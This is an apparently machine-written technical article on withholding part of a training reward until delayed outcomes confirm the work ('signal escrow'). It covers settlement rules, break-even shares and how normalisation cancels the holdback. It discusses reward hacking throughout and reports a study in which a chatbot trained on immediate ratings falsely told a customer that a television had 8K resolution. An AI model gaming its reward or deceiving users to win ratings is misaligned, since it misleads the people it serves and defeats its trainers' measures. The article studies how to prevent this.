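# Signal escrow in reinforcement learning: withholding part of a reward until delayed outcomes are confirmed

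## Background: rewards that are given before the outcome is known

Signal escrow is a way of training machine-learning systems in which the system receives part of its reward as soon as it finishes a task, and the rest only after a later check or a real-world outcome confirms that the work was good. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by making attempts and receiving a score for each. Standard methods assume that the score is final before the next round of learning begins. This is true for a game of chess, but often not for advice, software and business decisions, which are scored weeks before their outcomes are known.

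### How a reward changes a policy

A policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that the learning system uses to choose its actions. For a language model, an action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a larger step such as a web search. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from the prompt or starting state to the final output. The reward is a number assigned to what happened in the rollout.

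Where rewards come at several points in a rollout, the learner adds them up into a return and usually counts the later ones for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return. Training on language tasks with checkable answers mostly doesn't use discounting. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the only reward comes at the end of the episode and γ equals 1, so the return is the final score.

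A policy-gradient method turns that score into learning. The policy assigns a probability to every possible output. After a rollout, the training program works out which small change to the network's parameters would make that output more likely, and then moves the parameters in that direction by an amount that depends on the reward. In REINFORCE, the simplest such method, which *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) applies to a language model, the step is:

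change in parameters = learning rate × (R − b) × gradient of log π(output | prompt)

Here π is the policy and b is a baseline, roughly the policy's usual score on this prompt. The difference R − b is the advantage. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise from learning without changing its average direction over many rollouts.

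Methods differ in how they estimate the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default for language models, trains a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network, draws several rollouts for the same prompt, and uses their mean reward as the baseline. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives the advantage of each rollout as its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

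Suppose a model writes four programs for one prompt, which asks for a script to remove duplicate customer records. Programs A and B pass the unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, and C and D fail them. Two weeks later, B turns out to also delete records that aren't duplicates.

| Program | Score from unit tests | Advantage | Score after two weeks in use | Advantage |
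| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

An update on the early scores pushes the policy equally towards A and B. The late result concerns only B, but it changes all four advantages because B's score enters the mean and the standard deviation. If A had also failed in use, every score would equal the mean, and the prompt would not push the policy in any direction.

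Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a holdback that reduces every score by the same proportion. If all four early scores are multiplied by 0.6, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor and the advantages stay the same. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. Its advantages for the early scores are +0.5 and −0.5, and a 40% holdback reduces them to +0.3 and −0.3. Researchers proposed the variant because the division gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, not because of holdbacks. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a possible drawback of omitting the division, since a prompt on which just one attempt succeeded may be the one most worth learning from.

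### Why the score comes too early

Two kinds of reward dominate the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and provides the scores. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed checker provides the scores. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists unit tests, answer matching and theorem provers among the checkers. The outcome is known as soon as a theorem prover checks a proof. Unit tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down, so code that passes them may still fail in production under heavy load, on strange inputs or after other people change it.

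Human ratings come early for a different reason, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a reliance on foresight. For example, a shopping chatbot recommends a television, and the customer rates the conversation before buying the television. The value of the advice depends on whether the television meets her needs, so her rating is a forecast, based in large part on what the chatbot told her. The paper models the rating as the benefit she expects given her beliefs at the end of the conversation, and the chatbot's output can shift those beliefs. An answer can therefore raise the rating by leading to a better purchase or merely by making the purchase sound better.

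In commerce, the outcome can come weeks after the reward. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a customer that receives a short delivery and cuts its orders weeks later, and emergency local purchases that maintain service today but use cash needed for future stock. Some consequences are never recorded. For example, when shelves are empty, the sales log omits walk-in customers who left without buying.

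The delay can also come from engineering constraints. Raj (2026), in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*, lists programs that take time to execute, large judge models that run more slowly than small ones, and human review queues. Rewards from these sources can arrive several updates after the rollout, but standard PPO implicitly requires the reward before the next update.

Errors in an early score do harm mainly because they are not random. The update strengthens whatever scores above average, including outputs that score well because of a flaw in the scoring. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted it to measure, and the model need not intend it. Duan and colleagues name response length and style as biases that leave learned reward models open to reward hacking, in an abstract for ICML's *Oral 3B Reinforcement Learning* session in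 July 2026. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports a small training run in which the learned score kept climbing while performance on the actual tests collapsed.

### A late reward and a lump-sum reward

"Delayed reward" refers to two different problems. The reward for a rollout may arrive after training has continued without it, or the learner may receive only a single total for many actions, which doesn't identify the action that earned it.

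GRPO has the lump-sum problem even when the verdict arrives within a millisecond. Every token in a response receives the same advantage (*Learning from Own Solutions*, 2026), so in a program that passes its tests, a useless comment gets as much credit as the line that solved the problem. *RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, addresses this problem by spreading a final reward back over the earlier steps of the same episode, although its title refers to "delayed rewards". A customer's rating of a single recommendation three weeks after the purchase is delayed, but it doesn't need to be divided because it applies to only one recommendation.

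A reward can be delayed within a rollout, and its verification can be delayed as well, so a careful design tracks the two delays separately. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) assigns each reward to the step that earned it, regardless of when verification takes place. Discounting should therefore depend on the number of steps within the rollout, not on how many days verification took.

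Rewards can also be anonymous, a complication that *Policy Control with Delayed, Aggregate, and Anonymous Feedback* lists alongside delay and aggregation. A reward is anonymous if nobody can tell which action it belongs to, as when a month's profit reflects hundreds of decisions. Signal escrow cannot work on such a reward unless it can first be attributed, because the late result must be matched to the rollout whose reward was partly withheld.

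How much delay matters on its own is debatable. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that it mainly affects performance during learning. If the reward is not anonymous, meaning it can be traced to the action that earned it, it will eventually be credited correctly and the final policy need not suffer. This is a good argument for waiting until the outcome is known, but it is weaker for large language models in continuous training. By the time the outcome arrives, the policy may have been updated hundreds of times and may no longer produce anything like the rollout being rewarded.

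### Four ways to treat a late outcome

The simplest option is to train the policy only on the fast score (the estimate available as soon as the rollout ends) and ignore the late outcome. According to Raj, standard PPO does this by default. Ignoring the outcome adds no delay, but it leaves every error in the fast score uncorrected.

The second option is to wait for the outcome before giving any reward. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train models that forecast real events. At 8 p.m., the system issues a batch of yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and states a probability, and the system stores the whole rollout without a reward. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up what happened, fills in the missing rewards and updates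 the model. It doesn't score questions whose answers it can't retrieve. Three open-source models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds, so models can still learn when the entire reward is delayed. However, the questions were chosen to resolve within a day, and a software defect may take months to appear.

A designer who cannot wait for the outcome may try to predict it. Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate what happens after the customer acts on the advice, and show the evaluator the result before asking for a rating. In their main experiments, one model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the evaluator and the world. The simulation can be wrong, but its errors do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot cannot raise its rating by making the outcome sound better than it will be. This protection lasts only as long as the policy cannot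 influence the simulator. A fixed predictor that scores the policy's outputs directly gives another reward before the outcome is known, and the policy can learn to exploit it in the same way.

Signal escrow, the fourth treatment, gives part of the reward immediately and decides the rest later. Let f be the fast score, v the late result and h the withheld share, a fraction between 0 and 1. The policy learns at once from (1 − h) × f, and h × f is held until v arrives. For example, if f = 1 and h = 0.4, 0.6 counts immediately and 0.4 is held. The settlement rules then determine whether the policy receives the 0.4, loses it, or loses it and receives a further penalty. Setting h = 0, with no later correction, is the same as ignoring the late outcome, and setting h = 1 is the same as waiting for it. A value in between is intended to keep most of the speed of ignoring the late outcome while limiting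 what a policy can gain by exploiting flaws in the fast score.

### How settled the idea is

The term "signal escrow" is not established in the research literature. Papers on AI agents generally use "escrow" to refer to money. *RAILS* (2026) describes a coding agent that delivers its work but breaks a rule about software dependencies. The escrow releases $1,300 of the $1,500 fee, keeps $200 toward the cost of repair, and holds $500 of collateral through a 24-hour appeal window. In *TessPay* (2026), an agent must prove that it carried out the task before any payment leaves escrow. Both systems withhold payment much as signal escrow withholds reward, but they transfer money between parties and do not train a model.

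Signal escrow combines ideas from several lines of research that developed separately. Work on online learning has long dealt with delayed rewards, including rewards that arrive over several steps after a single action. In that work the environment splits the reward, whereas in signal escrow the designer does. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025), which is about tests of memory, briefly mentions that a reward can be delayed "in a certain proportion" and that both the proportion and the delay can be varied, but it does not develop the idea.

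Raj's method is the closest published method to signal escrow. It gives the full fast score immediately, withholding nothing, and keeps a queue of pending verdicts. When a verdict arrives, it adds the difference between the late and fast scores to a later update. The evidence consists of a theorem, simulations on small artificial decision problems, and calculations on 500 fixed responses from a language model, but no full training run at language-model scale. Reddy M and Karmakar propose a similar algorithm that immediately rewards a model's claims by an amount based on a learned predictor, queues the claims, and rewards or penalizes the model once the outcomes are known. Their experiments tested only retraining the predictor on known outcomes, not the rewards and penalties.

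Noisy and late signals from the real world are now a recognised research subject. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, hosted *RLxF*, a workshop on reinforcement learning from "world feedback", meaning signals such as energy use, system health or economic return in place of human ratings. The workshop's abstract lists the modelling of "noisy, delayed, and partially observed" feedback among its questions, and Raj presented his method there. The workshop is evidence that researchers are interested in such feedback, but not that their methods work. No published experiment appears to compare giving the full reward immediately, withholding all of it until the outcome is confirmed, and withholding only part of it on the same task, so claims about signal escrow as a whole are inferred from experiments on its parts.

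## How a withheld share of reward is booked and settled

To withhold part of a reward, the trainer (the software that runs the training) needs a record of the amount still withheld on each rollout and a rule for settling it. Nobody appears to have published a system that implements the whole procedure below. Raj's correction method uses similar bookkeeping, and the rest follows from the definitions by arithmetic.

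### The ledger

The trainer takes each rollout through six steps:

1. The policy finishes the rollout, and a fast scorer gives it a score f. The trainer stores the prompt, the output, the score, the version of the policy and the probability that the policy gave to each token.
2. The next update uses (1 − h)f as the reward for this rollout.
3. The trainer opens a ledger entry with the amount already paid, the amount held (hf) and a due date.
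4. On the due date a control event, such as an audit or a look at the sales figures, produces a verdict. The verdict may be a plain yes or no, or a late result v on the same scale as f.
5. A settlement rule turns the verdict into an amount, which can be negative. The trainer uses this amount as a further reward for the stored output in its next update.
6. The trainer closes the entry, so that a duplicate report cannot pay out twice.

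With h = 0.4, the script that deleted good customer records in the earlier example would earn 0.6 on the first day and lose the withheld 0.4 when the complaint arrives.

Settlement cannot undo the first update, because many other updates have changed the parameters since. The trainer stores the token probabilities so that the late update can account for how the policy has changed. This bookkeeping adds little overhead. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Raj found no slowdown distinguishable from noise.

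### Three settlement rules

Under release or forfeit, the trainer grants the withheld reward if the check confirms the work and cancels it otherwise. A blend adds hv, so the late result v replaces the fast score f for the withheld share h only. Full correction with clawback adds v − (1 − h)f, which brings the total to v and takes back reward already given if v is below (1 − h)f. The table shows the three rules for f = 0.8 and h = 0.4, where the policy has already received 0.48.

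| Rule | Total paid | Total if v = 1 | Total if v = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release or forfeit | (1 − h)f + hf if confirmed, (1 − h)f if not | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Blend | (1 − h)f + hv | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Full correction with clawback | v | 1.00 | 0 |

Release or forfeit is the easiest rule to run because it needs only a yes-or-no verdict. However, confirmed work receives the full fast score f, so if the fast scorer overrates long answers, those that pass the check stay overrated. The blend reduces this error by the fraction h, and full correction removes it.

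Under full correction, the withheld share h affects only when the reward is given. Raj's method is the case h = 0, and waiting for the outcome before giving any reward is the case h = 1.

Full correction relies entirely on v, so it passes all of the noise in v to the policy. A late result can be more trustworthy on average and still be noisy in a single case, for example when it depends on whether one customer complained. A blend with h = 0.4 passes on 40% of each error, and therefore 16% of the variance.

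### How large the withheld share has to be

Suppose that honest work on some task gets a fast score of 0.8 and passes the later check 90% of the time. An exploit, meaning an output that scores well through a flaw in the fast scorer, gets 1.0 and passes 20% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Under release or forfeit, the expected totals are:

honest work: 0.8(1 − h) + 0.8h × 0.9 = 0.8 − 0.08h

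exploit: 1.0(1 − h) + 1.0h × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8h

The totals are equal when 0.72h = 0.2, so the break-even share is h = 0.2/0.72, or about 28%.

| Withheld share h | Honest work | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

In general, let honest work have fast score f_H and pass with probability p_H, and let the exploit have f_E and p_E. The break-even share is:

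h* = (f_E − f_H) / [f_E(1 − p_E) − f_H(1 − p_H)]

The numerator is the exploit's lead in the fast score, and the denominator is how much more the exploit loses than honest work per unit of h. A better check raises the denominator, so a smaller share is enough. If the exploit passed the check 50% of the time, the break-even share would rise to 48%, and at 70% it would be 91%. Above 72% no share is large enough, because even with h = 1 the exploit's expected total exceeds the 0.72 that honest work earns. The formula also assumes that the control event examines every entry, and partial coverage raises the required share.

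A designer can also penalize rejected work, in addition to withholding the share. Suppose the exploit passes 80% of the time and h is 0.4. Before any penalty, honest work earns 0.768 on average and the exploit earns 0.92. A penalty of c lowers these averages by 0.1c and 0.2c respectively, so honest work earns more only if c exceeds 1.52, nearly twice the honest fast score. One honest attempt in ten would incur that penalty. With a check this weak, improving the check is probably better than adding a penalty.

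The break-even share depends on the settlement rule. If v is 1 for work that passes and 0 for work that fails, the break-even share for the blend in the original example is 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Full correction has no break-even share, because the expected totals are 0.9 and 0.2 for any withheld share h.

At h = 0.4, honest work earns 0.088 more than the exploit in total, but only after settlement. On the first day the exploit receives 0.60 and honest work 0.48, so the first update favours the exploit by 0.12. Settlement then favours honest work by 0.288 − 0.08 = 0.208. Until the first settlements arrive, the policy learns to cheat, though more slowly than if it received the full reward up front. Even this slowdown depends on conditions that common training software does not meet.

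### Payments that arrive late in the learner's own time

A discount factor can shrink the withheld share when the settlement counts as an event in the learner's own timeline, as it might for an agent that runs a shop and receives the settlement D steps after the decision. A discounting learner multiplies that settlement by γ^D, which is 0.37 when γ = 0.99 and D = 100. At h = 0.4, this lowers the honest total in the example from 0.768 to 0.585 and the exploit's total from 0.68 to 0.629. The exploit again has the higher total, although the check catches it as often as before.

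The trainer can repair this either by multiplying the withheld share by γ^(−D), which is 2.73 here, or by booking it to the original step, as if it had arrived with the initial share. Booking to the original step is usually safer, because after 500 steps the multiplier would be 152 and would magnify any error that the trainer has not booked at the original step. With γ = 1, the usual setting for checkable language tasks, the problem doesn't arise unless someone adds a discount for the age of the verdict.

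Raj's method includes such an age discount, and the accompanying theorem shows that the correction falls short by whatever fraction the discount removes. For a fixed delay, the trainer can restore the full correction by dividing by the discount, which is the γ^(−D) multiplier again. Raj also simulated a comparison method with γ = 0.5, which keeps only 3% of a correction that is five updates late. It reduced the error in the policy by a factor of 1.5, compared with 27 when the discount was close to 1. The simulation doesn't support the theorem at every point, though. Raj's own method reduced the error more with a very mild discount than with none (a factor of 48 against 27), but the confidence intervals overlap widely.

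### Why an advance that comes back in full is harmless in theory

Agents have learned unintended behaviour from extra rewards. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards its goal and not penalised for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen was presenting, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. (A state is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next.) For a move from s to s′, the learner receives an extra

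F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding F to the reward, known as potential-based reward shaping, does not change which policies are best. With F, the cyclist would have lost the same amount of reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

Full correction with clawback is a form of potential-based shaping, which adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the real reward at each step. Here the real reward is v, which the trainer gives at settlement, and Φ is the outstanding balance, meaning the advances the trainer has given and not yet taken back. Suppose γ = 1 and the trainer gives an advance of 0.48. The balance rises from 0 to 0.48, so F = +0.48. While the entry is open, the balance doesn't change and F = 0. At settlement the balance returns to 0, so F = −0.48. The two nonzero values of F cancel, leaving a total reward of v.

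With γ below 1, the balance has to grow like a debt with interest. An advance of a at step t requires γΦ = a, so the balance after the advance is a/γ. To keep F at zero until the entry settles, the balance must grow by a factor of 1/γ each step, reaching a/γ^D at settlement, D steps after the advance. The clawback is therefore aγ^(−D), and its effect on the return, discounted to step t, is exactly −a. The multiplier γ^(−D) is the same as in the previous section, and v needs it too if the designer wants its full value to count from the original step.

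So an advance leads to the same best policy as waiting for v, however inaccurate the fast scorer is. The result does not cover release-or-forfeit or the blend, because both let the policy keep (1 − h)f permanently. This changes the objective, which is why they have a break-even share. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem's converse with its qualifications: among extra rewards that depend only on the transition, no other form preserves the best policy in every problem, apart from rescaling the reward.

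The guarantee has conditions, and a real ledger can break them.

The outstanding balance has to be part of the state. This is fairly simple for a language model, because the state includes the text written so far, and the trainer can work out the balance from the finished text and its recorded score without the model having to read the ledger. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the whole history of states, as an outstanding balance does. If the designer leaves the balance out of the state, the potential depends on the action instead. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) shows that the learned value of each action then shifts by a different amount, and the learner picks the wrong action unless it adds the shift back before choosing.

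Every entry also has to settle. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this as a requirement that the potential be zero in every terminal state. If 10% of entries lapse without a verdict, an exploit with f = 1 and h = 0.4 still earns an average of 0.06 that should have been taken back. The trainer can satisfy the theorem by taking back the advance on lapsed entries, but then even good work earns nothing when its entry lapses. A long-running system also needs a maximum observation window, because the theorem assumes a bounded potential when there is no final step, and the balance on an open entry grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, without limit if the entry never closes.

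Finally, the trainer must deduct the amount it originally gave, as recorded in the ledger, because the fast scorer may have changed and might now give a different amount. Changing the scorer is allowed only under this condition. The guarantee also holds for potentials that change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes.

The theorem doesn't describe how a learner reaches the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, shaping has the same effect on the updates as starting from different estimates. An advance is then like an initial guess that later experience corrects. The comparison is loose for a language model trained by policy gradient, which has no such table of estimates. If early advances push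 the model so far towards an exploit that it stops producing honest attempts, the ledger will have no honest entries to settle, and the correction can do little.

### How normalisation cancels the withheld share

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the effect of withholding the same fraction of every reward, so the immediate update keeps its full strength. The later settlement goes through the same division, which makes the problem worse.

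For example, a group might contain two honest outputs (f = 0.8) and two exploits (f = 1.0), with a withheld share of h = 0.4. The trainer first gives each honest output a reward of 0.48 and each exploit 0.60. If the check then confirms both honest outputs and catches both exploits, the trainer releases another 0.32 for each honest output and nothing for the exploits.

| Advantage | First update | Settlement | Sum |
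| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, mean subtracted only | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Exploit, mean subtracted only | +0.06 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Honest, also divided by standard deviation | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Exploit, also divided by standard deviation | +1 | −1 | 0 |

If the trainer only subtracts the mean, honest work comes out ahead by the right amount. If it also applies the division, a perfect check only cancels the first update, and the withheld share has no effect, with the same result for h = 0.05 and h = 0.95. The argument about potentials fails for the same reason. An advance and its clawback cancel only if the trainer divides both by the same number, and here it uses a separate divisor for each.

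Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give exact formulas for the difference when rewards are right-or-wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The size of the GRPO update is σ times the contrast between right and wrong answers. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, so its update is σ² times the same contrast. Withholding a share h of the reward multiplies only the Dr. GRPO update by 1 − h. Bay and Yearick also note that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step that changes the objective.

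When a group has two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards keeps only the sign of the difference between them, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. Withholding different amounts from the two therefore has no effect unless it reverses the order of their rewards.

PPO is also affected. Many implementations divide advantages by the standard deviation of the batch or of a smaller minibatch, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The effect is milder if each batch mixes new rollouts with settlements, because both are then divided by the same number and keep their relative sizes.

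The best experimental evidence comes from a study of a different extra reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated tasks such as ALFWorld, a set of household chores in text form. At each step, the agents received a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would see next. This reward was the change in prediction accuracy multiplied by 0.1, so its total over an episode could never exceed 0.1, while the reward for completing a chore was 10. All eleven runs that kept this extra reward alongside the ordinary division collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting perfectly but completing no chores.

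The collapse came from groups in which every attempt failed. In those groups, the prediction reward was almost the only difference between attempts, and the division scaled that difference up to full size. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 left the advantages at about ±7 and did not prevent the collapse. Removing only the division restored the success rate to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of agents trained without the extra reward. Many of these comparisons rest on a single run. The theorem by Ng and colleagues also did not strictly apply, because the potential depended on the policy's own predictions. Still, the cancellation follows from simple algebra, and the experiment shows that it can ruin a real training run.

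Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify a checker's mistake in a settlement group. If 15 of 16 entries with equal fast scores pass and one fails, the failure gets an advantage of −3.87 and each success gets +0.26. This is fine if the verdict is right, but if the checker was wrong to fail that entry, the update strongly penalizes good work. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows by derivation that the noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so a group in which almost everything passes produces the noisiest updates.

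When the mean is subtracted, with or without the division, settlement has no effect on a group whose entries all forfeit, because they all receive zero. The first update stands, and it still favors whichever bad output had the highest fast score. If every output passes the unit tests, the first update is empty, but settlement can produce a useful one if an output later fails in use. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a large set of mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong. Settlement under release or forfeit can help only the groups that are all right.

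Removing the division did no harm in Wang's experiments, but it did elsewhere. *GDPO* (2026) reports on a small model that learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Average accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it, but the share of answers in the correct format fell from 76% to zero. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division because it acts as an adaptive step size. A designer who removes it to suit the ledger should expect to retune the rest of the training.

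### What the optimiser does to the scale

Even after the division is removed, the optimiser can also cancel a uniform holdback. Most neural networks learn with Adam or one of its relatives, which adjust the step for each parameter. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient shrinks to 60% of its size, the numerator and denominator shrink equally and the step does not change. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) finds the same cancellation in optimisers that keep only the direction of a matrix of gradients.

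*CreditFilter* (2026) lists the exceptions: a factor introduced mid-run, active gradient clipping (a cap on gradient size), and a significant ε, the small constant Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

When the gradient's scale changes partway through a run, the effect on step size fades slowly. Applying the algebra in *CreditFilter* to a steady gradient that drops to 60%, with Adam's default settings and a long history before the drop, gives a step of 61% of its former size after 50 updates, 78% after 1,000 and 96% after 3,000. Wang's runs lasted 150 updates. In a run of that length, a holdback would shrink the updates if it started partway through, but not if it applied from the first update.

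Adam's constant ε rarely matters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) calculates the scaling factor at which ε halves Adam's step, which is ε divided by the typical gradient of a single parameter. For illustration, a total gradient of length 1 spread over 7 billion parameters gives each one a gradient of about 0.000012. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the trainer would have to withhold more than 99.9% of the reward to halve the step.

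The withheld share still matters under Adam, which cancels only a scale factor common to all the gradients. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows that when several sources contribute to one batch, Adam rescales the mixture without changing its composition. In a batch that combines first payments and settlements, h therefore still sets the balance between them, and the break-even calculation depends only on this balance. The holdback also affects the balance between the reward and any penalty outside it, such as the usual one for drifting too far from the original model. If the holdback shrinks the rewards but not the penalty, the penalty gains weight. However, a uniform holdback cannot slow learning from the fast score under Adam while the first settlements are pending, so the designer has to lower the learning rate to do that.

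### Two ways to make the share count

The trainer can apply the weights after the division, multiplying the advantages by 1 − h in the first update and by h at settlement. Weights applied there do have an effect. At the largest model size, Wang also trained agents to predict observations through a separate term in the training objective, which bypasses the division. One run got stuck at zero success with this term at full weight, while the same run at half weight reached 65%. This is only one pair of runs, but it agrees with the algebra.

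But weighting after the division changes the break-even share. In the group of four above, honest outputs now get −(1 − h) at first and +h at settlement, a sum of 2h − 1. They come out ahead only if h exceeds 50%, whereas the formula gives 20% for a check that never errs. To keep the formula valid, the trainer can store the standard deviation of the original fast scores in the ledger and divide by it in both updates, with no further weights. In the example, this standard deviation is 0.1. With h = 0.4, honest outputs get −0.6 and then +1.6, a sum of +1, and the break-even share is 20% again. The stored value needs a lower limit because it is zero for groups with equal fast scores. Nobody seems to have tested this variant.

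The alternative is to compute and normalise the reward once, at settlement. The trainer can still combine the two scores, for instance as (1 − h)f + hv. Even with the division, h determines which outputs score higher, though not by how much. The drawback is that the policy learns nothing until the verdict arrives.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) show the simplest case, in which only the late result counts. They trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, to forecast news events. The model made four forecasts for each event, and the trainer scored each one by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. The trainer then subtracted the group's mean score but did not divide by the standard deviation. If an event occurs and the forecasts were 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the advantages are −0.21, −0.06, +0.08 and +0.19. Four forecasts within a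 percentage point of each other would get advantages close to zero, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would have scaled them up to full size.

Turtel and colleagues trained a model to forecast events that had already happened by the time of training, and hid the outcomes from it. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and it beat an untrained model with seven times as many parameters. The result supports computing the reward once from the real outcome, but the trainer never had to wait for an outcome.

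## What late confirmation protects against

Withholding part of a reward works only if exploits fail the later check more often than honest work does, so late confirmation is best suited to outputs that make someone expect a good outcome without improving the outcome. Liang and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on such outputs.

### Raising the expectation without improving the outcome

In one of Liang and colleagues' simulated shops, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation could see that two of the three sets had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and that the listing for the third, at $1,010, gave no resolution. It told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it.

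Liang and colleagues call the benefit that the customer expects when the conversation ends its foresight value. Its hindsight value is the benefit expected by a world model, meaning a model that predicts outcomes, which has not seen the conversation. In simplified form:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (the set has 8K resolution or it doesn't), U(s) is how well the customer's decision turns out in that state, b(s) is the probability she gives that state after the conversation, and P(s) is the probability the world model gives it. The chatbot's claims can change b but not P, so they affect the hindsight value only by changing what she decides to buy.

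Suppose that a suitable set is worth +1 to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and that 30% of sets with no stated resolution have 8K. If the chatbot falsely assures her and she becomes 95% confident, the foresight value of buying is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, she buys nothing and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the false assurance by 0.90, while training on hindsight favours the honest answer by 0.40.

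### The simulated shops

Liang and colleagues built three tasks on this pattern, covering shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each scenario offers three options from one of ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. Every option has a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot sees the full table, but the customer sees at most the prices.

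True utility, the measure of success, is 0 if the customer chooses nothing and −1 if her choice lacks the feature she required. If her choice has the feature, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. Buying the $1,860 television when the $1,438 one also has the feature scores 0.77.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, made the purchase and judged which of two shops had given better service. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and also wrote 1,200 test scenarios.

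The judge compared the shops under three conditions. With immediate feedback, it had no information about how the purchases turned out. With partial hindsight, it first received some of that information, such as whether the purchased item had the required feature. With oracle hindsight, it first received all of it.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots both with PPO and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The first version of the paper gives Liang and colleagues' full results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

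| Feedback in training | Rating (PPO) | True utility (PPO) | Rating (DPO) | True utility (DPO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

When PPO was trained on immediate feedback, at least 71% of customers must have bought something without the feature they needed, because that is the only result that scores below zero. Their ratings were still almost perfect. Partial hindsight raised utility by 0.89, and oracle hindsight added only another 0.06, not much more than the reported margins of about 0.03 on each figure. Most of the gain therefore came from limited information about the outcome.

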